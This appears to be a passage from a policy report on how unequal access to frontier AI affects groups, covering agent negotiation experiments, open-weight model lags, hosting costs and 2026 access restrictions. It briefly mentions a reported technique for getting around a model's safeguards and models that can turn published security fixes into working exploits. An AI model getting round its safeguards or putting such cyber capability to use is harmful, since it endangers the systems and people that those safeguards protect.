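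Both papers assume that better hardware and algorithms reach everybody. If the leading developers keep their best methods secret, cheap models will catch up more slowly. On a measure with a ceiling, they will still get to the ceiling eventually as long as some progress is shared, but a tenant could have to wait a very long time for that.

### What happens when unequal agents meet

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets and at most 30 rounds. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated.

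To measure the financial loss from negotiating against a stronger agent, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. They compared the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. Weak buyers paid 1–2% more than a strong buyer did when facing a strong seller, and weak sellers got 7–14% less than a strong seller did when facing a strong buyer.

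Both the paper and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article about the experiment, describe the 14% as lost profit. But the underlying figures are for the price, and a seller's costs don't fall when the price does. If a product cost a firm $80 and sold for $86 instead of the expected $100, the firm would make 70% less profit than it expected.

Nobody owned these goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend, and Claude agents then traded for them with no human involvement. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model,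 instead. Afterwards people exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each a difference of 12–13% of the $20 average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

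The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, or it could reflect a real preference that a sample of 28 is too small to confirm. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, although the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and may not have been looking for a bad deal. If the same holds elsewhere, surveys that ask people whether AI has treated them fairly will miss much of the disadvantage, and assessors will have to compare prices.

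Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that a generally stronger model isn't always the stronger bargainer. They ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. General ability predicted the winner among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. But general ability didn't predict the winner between models from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains from trade when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. An assessor who wants to know how far behind a group is at bargaining should therefore test bargaining rather than rely on a general ranking of models.

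Their results also show that a fixed level of capability matters. The weakest tier of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top. A middle-tier agent therefore avoids nearly all of these contracts, but it can still get a smaller share than a stronger opponent.

Results from simple haggling may understate the problem, because in the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the differences between models grew as the market became more complex. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions certifying agents as one remedy, so that each deals only with others of similar ability. This would help the weaker side, but those with better agents would have little reason to sign up.

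### A rule for choosing

The choice of measure depends on whether a group's result would get worse if its opponent's AI improved while its own stayed the same. If it wouldn't, a fixed level of capability is the right measure. If it would, the right measure is the distance between the group's AI and the systems its opponent can actually use, which may be well short of the frontier. When a task has stages of both kinds, they need to be measured separately.

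Suppose the landlord in the tenant's appeal gave one month's notice when the law requires two. A better AI can't help the landlord change the date on the letter, so a fixed level is the right measure. The assessor could test a system that tenants can afford on past cases and check how often it finds the right ground and the right deadline. The pass mark should be high, because a tenant can lose their home by missing one deadline. The distance to the strongest system starts to matter if the two sides dispute the facts and the landlord's lawyers write a persuasive reply. The required level can also rise over time. Sharp and colleagues warn that if governments start designing public services around agents, people without agents could lose out. A system that was good enough for the old process might fail in the new one.

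The distance to the strongest is the more useful measure for a small building firm bidding against a national contractor. Suppose both could build a school extension for $100,000, and AI cuts the small firm's costs to $92,000 and the contractor's to $90,000. The small firm's costs have fallen by 8%, but if the lowest bid wins, it will now lose every time. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in a winner-takes-all contest the leader can keep winning even while the two sides' performance converges, because a tiny lead is enough.

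Most contracts aren't quite like that, since buyers also care about quality and reputation, and luck plays a part. In a standard model of such contests, two sides have strengths s₁ and s₂, and the first wins s₁ / (s₁ + s₂) of the time. A contractor three times as strong as its rival would win three contracts in four. The most direct evidence is the share of contracts that small firms win before and after both sides adopt AI, allowing for other changes. The small firm also has to meet a fixed level first, because a bid missing a required document won't be considered, however low its price. It may also face a stronger AI agent when it sells to a big customer. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

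The newspaper investigating a ministry needs both measures. Suppose the ministry has already published 40,000 invoices, and the paper wants to find payments to companies owned by the minister's relatives. Those invoices won't change, so the paper needs a system that reaches a fixed level of capability and enough money to run it on all of them. An assessor could test the system by planting a few suspicious payments among thousands of ordinary ones.

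Next year's invoices are different, because officials may use AI to work out what the newspaper will search for and disguise the payments accordingly. The gap between the newspaper's AI capability and the ministry's then matters, but the newspaper doesn't have to match the ministry, because it needs to find only one bad payment. If there are 20 such payments and each has a 90% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, the newspaper has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

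## Measuring how long each group waits

A newspaper that wants to search a ministry's invoices with AI can pay to use the strongest model on sale the day it comes out. But if the invoices were leaked and the editors won't send them to an AI company, the newspaper has to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. It may then have to wait longer, until a model that good runs on a machine it can afford.

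A *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance and the date a given recipient group can use it:

lag = date the group can first use a model at that level − date any model first reached that level

Most published measurements are for open-weight models, because both dates are easy to find. They measure the wait for an independent copy, which the original developer can't withdraw. People willing to rent the closed model may not have to wait at all.

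### From test scores to days

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the first date a closed model scored at least as high and the date the open model's weights were released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for major releases since 2024, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo's weights came out 175 days later, on 1 December. Older releases fall in the same range, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind.

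K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, but its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, so the lag on release day understates how far behind its users are on average. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model overtook it, its lag had reached about 194 days by 3 November, and K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 the next day. Over those hundred days, a newspaper using the best open model would have been about 145 days behind on average, which is more than the lag of either model on release day.

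Release lags also leave out waits that haven't ended. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368 points, and nobody knows when an open model will match it. If open developers stopped catching up altogether, the past release lags would not change but the current lag would keep growing, so an assessor should record both.

Even the current estimate of the lag is probably too short. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The rule also slightly understates the lag, because it uses the date of the first closed model to match or beat the open one, and that model may be the better of the two.

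### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch used an index that combines many tests and calculated the lag for every day of the period instead of only on release days.

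The four-month average lag depends on how Epoch AI handled uncertainty. Epoch AI resampled its test results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a very lenient standard. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

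A lag in months also doesn't show how much progress happened in those months, so the gap in ability can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose the length of task that the best closed model can complete doubles every seven months. A rival four months behind can then do tasks about two-thirds as long. If the doubling time falls to four months, a rival with the same lag can do tasks only half as long.

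Lags also vary by skill. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best open model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Open models were about seven months behind at understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag for cyber in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.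 AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

That narrowing may not last. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, so its lag couldn't show how long open developers would take to match the new ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The AISI and CAISI findings are compatible, because an open model can be only a few months behind and still much weaker if closed models improved a lot in those months.

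A developer can also hold back one ability while releasing the rest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. This lowered K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. The 64-day lag is for general ability, so it may understate the lag for hacking.

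Whether a short lag is good for the public also depends on the skill. The newspaper gains if a model that can read invoices arrives sooner. A hospital may prefer a freely downloadable model that can break into its network to arrive later, so that it has more time to fix its systems. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best models, but Epoch AI found that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes but not yet sent them to users.

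The choice of test can affect the measured lag even more than the choice of skill. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. Across 17 tests, open models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

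Another possible explanation is that people who run private tests often use another company's servers to avoid sending the questions to the model's developer, and that company may run the model slightly badly. This would make open models look further behind than they are. Private tests still seem a better guide for the newspaper, because its invoices haven't been used to train any model, and it may well use another company's servers too.

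Results for K3.1 Pro differ just as much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of computer tasks, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so on that test alone there was hardly any lag. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens when real users give them long tasks, including whether users complain or have to correct them. The Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro came first among open models there, but only 13th overall.

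A careful assessor would use the lag measured for the particular skill, on private tests if possible. If no such measurement exists, four to six months is a reasonable starting figure for general ability in 2026, though it is more likely to be too short than too long.

### Why a free download may be useless at home

All these lags end on the day the weights come out, which isn't the day most people can run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the model, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits to save space, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights take up

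2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the owner would need 44 cards to hold the 1,400 gigabytes of weights. At the price Epoch AI gave in August 2025, just under $2,500 each, the cards would have cost about $110,000. The owner would also need computers to connect them and extra memory for the text the model is processing. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take 5.6 terabytes and fill 175 cards.

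K3.1 Pro uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time. It is a further-trained version of K3, whose design Moonshot AI describes in *Kimi K3*. K3 contains 896 blocks of parameters called *experts*. For each token, it uses 16 experts that it selects and two that are always active. About 104 billion parameters are active for each token, or 3.7% of the total.

This cuts the computation for each token from 5.6 trillion arithmetic operations to about 208 billion, since each active parameter needs roughly two. All 2.8 trillion parameters still have to be stored where the computer can access them quickly, because the next token may need different experts, and which ones can't be predicted.

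A patient owner could keep the weights on an ordinary drive and load only the parameters needed for each token. Each token needs 104 billion parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need more than seven seconds to load them, so an answer of 1,000 tokens could take about two hours. Keeping the most-used parameters in memory would shorten this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the hosted model's speed as 77 tokens a second, so the same answer takes 13 seconds.

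In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, which Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 53 on a general index. OpenAI's o1, released 236 days earlier, scored 52, and its o3-mini, released 180 days earlier, scored 55, so Qwen3 was about six to eight months behind. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, which would make the lag on real work somewhat longer.

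That estimate is now old, and as of late October 2026, Epoch AI's list of its research on open models included no newer one for gaming cards. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 4 bits each, that model's parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes, which would fit on one gaming card. The score is between those of o1 (142.8, December 2024) and o3 (147.3, April 2025), so the model was about 10 to 14 months behind.

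This estimate assumes that a compressed copy run at home performs as well as the hosted version, and the score's margin of error could shift it by months. Still, it shows no sign that gaming cards were catching up, and the wait was much longer than the 64 days for K3.1 Pro's weights.

### Renting an open model

Most people who use a large open model will rent it from a company that hosts it. Moonshot was the first to offer K3.1 Pro, opening its paid service on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. It released the weights 12 days after opening the service. Other companies can't host a model until they have the weights, but they can then do so quickly. When K3's weights came out on 27 July, Willison (2026) noted that seven hosts were already selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

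K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10. Suppose the tenants' union runs its forty thousand filings through K3.1 Pro, and each filing uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The 200 million input tokens would cost $400 and the 40 million output tokens another $400, for a total of $800. That is less than 1% of what the 44 gaming cards would have cost, and the union wouldn't have to maintain the machines itself.

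A weaker model would be cheaper still. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, compared K3.1 Pro with two new models built for low cost, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. For equal amounts of input and output, K3.1 Pro cost 16 times as much as either at off-peak times. If the same ratio held for the union's filings, the bill would drop to about $50.

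Open models can also be much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In an older pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so another host might charge more or less.

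For a group with little money, the price can matter more than the release date. If the union could spend only $1 on each of these tasks, it could not afford Opus 4.5 when it came out in November 2025 and had to wait another five months for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag for a poor group therefore lasts until a good enough model fits its budget, and an assessor should state that budget along with the lag.

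Competition between hosts protects customers in ways that a single seller doesn't. If one host raises its price, changes the model or turns the union away, the union can go to another. Customers still aren't fully independent, though. Hosts handle their customers' documents, so the newspaper with leaked files may still refuse to use one. Hosts also need expensive data-centre chips, and the developer can keep some control through the licence. K3's licence, for instance, includes a condition under which a company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Competition also hadn't lowered the price when K3 came out, since most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot.

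### How much of the catching up is distillation

AsiaOne's sources disagreed about whether distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. The answer matters for forecasting lags because, if open developers depend on copying answers from stronger models, a closed developer could slow them down by selling less access or policing its customers better.

Anthropic's complaint attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Moonshot has the strongest open model, even though far more exchanges were attributed to MiniMax. This suggests that the number of copied answers doesn't determine how fast a company catches up, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected, and only to its own models. A few well-chosen answers may also be worth more than millions of ordinary ones,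 since the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers needed only about 5,000.

Moonshot explains its latest progress differently. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company used much more computing power to train K3 further, mainly through reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. This raised the model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index from about 44 to 55 without Moonshot repeating the expensive first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can work without a stronger model to copy, but the two explanations are compatible because a developer can train a model on a rival's answers and then use reinforcement learning.

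Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from restrictions on them, and Chinese developers want credit for their own research.

The lags provide a crude test of whether distillation is the main cause of catching up. Anthropic published its complaint in February 2026 and said it was strengthening its defences. If distillation were the main cause and the defences worked, lags should have grown afterwards. Instead, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Perhaps distillation isn't the main cause, or the defences failed. The Information's report that Chinese developers had moved on to distilling GPT-6 Astra suggests that they could still get the answers they wanted.

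Distillation probably explains some of how open developers catch up, but not most of it, and nobody has published a good estimate of its share. A developer can't distil a model it can't query, so the open-weight lag is likely to grow if closed developers stop selling their strongest models to the general public. The size of that increase would be the best evidence yet of how much distillation had contributed.

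### The wait for each recipient group

The table measures waits from 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level that K3.1 Pro later matched, except in the entries for Amazon and gaming cards, which are based on other models and dates. "Same day" applies only in countries where Anthropic sells access. All the entries show when a group could have used a model, whether or not anyone in it did.

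| Recipient group | Buying access to the closed model | Renting an open model of equal ability | Building or running its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Had it before release; how long before is unknown | Not needed | Had it before release; how long before is unknown |
| Rival developers | Same day, if the developer will sell to them | 52 days | 52 days for Moonshot; 175 days for Amazon to match an earlier, weaker model |
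| Governments | Unknown, since some may get access before release | 52 days | Unknown |
| Large firms | Same day | 52 days | 64 days or more, with data-centre hardware |
| Small firms | Same day, if they can pay | 52 days, if they can pay | Unknown; on one gaming card, the same as for individuals |
| Civil society | Same day, if they can pay | 52 days, if they can pay | Unknown; on one gaming card, the same as for individuals |
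| Individuals | Same day, if they can pay | 52 days, if they can pay | On one gaming card, 6 to 12 months in August 2025 and very roughly 10 to 14 months in February 2026; unknown since then |

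## Finding out who may use the strongest models

In May 2026 a tenants' union could not have bought access to Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had picked the roughly fifty organisations that were using it and wasn't selling access to anyone else. The "same day" entries in the table above apply only to models that anyone may buy. Where a developer or a government picks the users, an assessor also needs to know how it picks them.

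One way to find out is to keep an *access register*, a table with a row for each model that answers six questions:

1. *Who may use it?* Count the organisations by recipient group, and note how many of them the developer has named.
2. *Which abilities do they get?* Two groups may have the same model with different safeguards.
3. *Who decides?* Record who announces the decision and anyone else who could block it.
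4. *What are the published criteria?* "None" and "secret" are both useful answers.
5. *How long does access last?*
6. *Who can withdraw it, and how fast?*

When the rules change, the assessor should add a new row to the register and keep the old one, because a group that has lost access once could lose it again. If people dispute a fact, the assessor should record both versions.

### Project Glasswing

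Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then its best model for writing software, in early April 2026. Its coding ability also made it very good at finding security flaws in other people's software. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Instead it set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have a similar model.

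Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia count as rival developers because they or their parent companies develop AI models. Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Palo Alto Networks are other large firms, though Apple also trains models and could go in either group. The only civil society organisation is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software and gets much of its money from corporate members. The list includes no small firms, individuals or government agencies. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them in the announcement.

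On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. One published criterion was that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet its security requirements before they got the model.

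This is a sensible way to choose who should repair software first, but it favours big organisations. A local newspaper would never qualify, because hardly anyone else depends on its code. The newspaper benefits when a partner fixes the software it runs on, even without access to the model. However, Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and people outside the programme couldn't use it for other work either, such as reading invoices or court filings.

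The programme was small even as a way of repairing software. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means only 200,000, the programme's 200 or so partners were about one in a thousand of that group.

Mythos Preview also cost participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the union's forty thousand filings would have cost $10,000, compared with $800 on Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants.

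Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with safeguards that blocked or limited help with hacking and dangerous biology. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic was now withholding particular abilities from the public instead of the whole model, which is much better for users such as newspapers that don't need help with hacking.

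### Nineteen days in June

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for all users because it could not reliably check customers' nationality as they logged in. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

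The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had a product to defend, and the government may have known more than it disclosed, but it gave outsiders no evidence they could check.

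Selected American organisations got a model back days before the general public did. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Glasswing's foreign partners weren't in that first group. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

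Anthropic also agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. American and British officials had already helped to test Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, so the agreement strengthened an existing practice. It also partly fills a gap in the table of waits, because it shows that some governments can use a closed model weeks before anyone can buy it, at least for testing.

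### What a customer owns

A customer who rents a closed model can use it only while the developer and its government allow it. Fable's ordinary customers lost access within hours of the order, though nobody had accused them of anything. The order would not have affected a newspaper running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, after the shutdown. Companies that had connected their software to Fable 5 had more trouble, because they had to find every tool that called it and switch to a replacement. Greenberg Traurig warned them to check that the replacement also met their legal and contractual obligations.

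A cut-off like this costs little for routine work. Suppose Fable 5 is worth $100 a day to a small building firm and the next best model is worth $80. Losing Fable for 19 days costs the firm 19 × $20 = $380, about 1% of the $36,500 that Fable would be worth over a year. It would not make sense for the firm to spend $110,000 on gaming cards to avoid that loss.

Losing access to a model can do more harm when someone who dislikes what the customer is doing chooses the timing. A newspaper might need the model most in the week before it publishes a story about a minister, and losing it then could force the paper to drop the story. The June order wasn't aimed at any particular customer, but it showed that a government could remove a model from the market in an evening, without a court hearing or a published reason.

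It also affected so many people that the government had a reason to end it quickly. A later order may affect fewer people. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider which of their users were foreign nationals, and if developers learn to check this reliably, the government could exclude foreigners without affecting any American customers. Such an order might therefore last longer.

A government can still ban people from using a model whose weights they own, and their copy doesn't improve when the developer releases a better model. For most groups, the realistic way to protect their access is to rent an open model that several companies host, ideally in more than one country, so that no single company or government can end their access.

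### Twenty partners and a disputed list

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model. It had shown the government its plans beforehand and, at the government's request, first gave access to what it called a small group of trusted partners. It had told officials who was taking part. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, but OpenAI didn't name them publicly, so an assessor can't sort them into recipient groups.

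It is also unclear who decided which customers got access. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. But The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied with the process but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company planned to open the model to everyone within weeks.

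In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and companies share reports of software flaws and decide which to repair first. The same week, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also give the White House control over which organisations could use new frontier models. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government would have to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its own cybersecurity model.

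The White House denied this. An official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, that companies engage with it voluntarily, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Quartz also reported these comments.

The denial deserves some weight. CNBC relied on one or two unnamed people. The White House (2026) announcement describes Gold Eagle as a system for finding and patching flaws and doesn't mention approving anyone's access. President Trump had created the clearinghouse on 2 June through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), and nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of AI model releases. When Anthropic released a new Mythos model in November, organisations applied for access through Anthropic's own verification programmes.

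But the same executive order invites developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The Decoder reported on 9 June that Anthropic would widen access to Mythos 5 in coordination with the government. OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks after officials forced a competitor's best models offline. A company in that position may think it unwise to refuse, even if the law allows it to.

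Most likely, the companies formally chose their partners, and the government could object informally with a good chance of success. The register should list the company as the decision-maker and note that some people have reported a government veto and others have denied it. Evidence that a company gave a partner access despite the government's objection would largely settle the matter in the White House's favour.

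### A rulebook the public can't read

The executive order also told officials to design a voluntary process for reviewing the strongest models. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others came to the White House on 4 August to go through the process. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies there agreed to it and that the administration doesn't plan to publish it.

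Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. A developer can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, during which the model stays in a secure environment and the developer's employees have limited access to it. Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether any foreign government could be one.

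Under the executive order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, who get it before the public. If the partners then had it to themselves for two months, as Glasswing's did, the public would get it up to about three months after the government. The order also calls for officials to help some modest organisations get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but not newspapers, unions or charities.

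Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework calls for detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Those logs would give an assessor the information needed for the register. Even a count by recipient group would help, without exposing anything dangerous.

### The position in November

On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, both priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When a question to Fable sets off the safeguards for cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers it instead. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos.

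Outside those two subjects, the public loses very little. On a test of scientific research tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. A newspaper using a model to read invoices would have no reason to apply for Mythos. It might worry more about confidentiality, since Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Anthropic introduced the same rule for Fable 5 in June.

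This was the best position the public had been in all year, but it may not last. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable ones (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Fable 5.2 stayed on sale, so nobody lost access they already had. But the gap between what Anthropic has and what it sells may grow until the company has improved those systems. Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which should limit that gap. Amodei said the delay could run past January if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

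The register for 2026 then looks like this:

| Model and dates | Who could use it | Who decided | Published criteria | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April to June | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more approved in June; most of those named are large companies | Anthropic | From June, the harm that an attack on the partner's code could do | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | Anyone in countries where Anthropic sells access, with safeguards | Anthropic | Ordinary terms of sale | Anthropic or the US government |
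| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | At first no customers; from late June, over 100 American companies and agencies for Mythos 5 only | US government | None | US government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, from 26 June | About 20 undisclosed organisations | OpenAI, at the US government's request | None | OpenAI; possibly the US government |
| Models under the August framework | The government for up to 30 days, then trusted partners | Developers and the US government | Secret | Unknown |
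| Fable 5.2, from 9 November | Anyone in countries where Anthropic sells access, with safeguards | Anthropic | Ordinary terms of sale | Anthropic or the US government |
| Mythos 5.2, from 9 November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic; people have reported and denied a US government veto | Legitimate work in security or life sciences | Anthropic or the US government |

### Models that only the developer has

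At first, only the company that made a model can use it, and some models are never released. Unreleased models need their own row at the top of the register, though most of its cells will be blank because outsiders rarely know that a particular model exists, let alone which employees may use it.

The developer's staff can use a new model a few weeks before customers do, and without the safeguards that customers face. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Anthropic's scientists had used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their protein design work roughly tenfold, while outside biologists were still waiting for an access programme. A developer can also use each new model to help build the next one, while a rival with the same talent and money would still be working with older tools.

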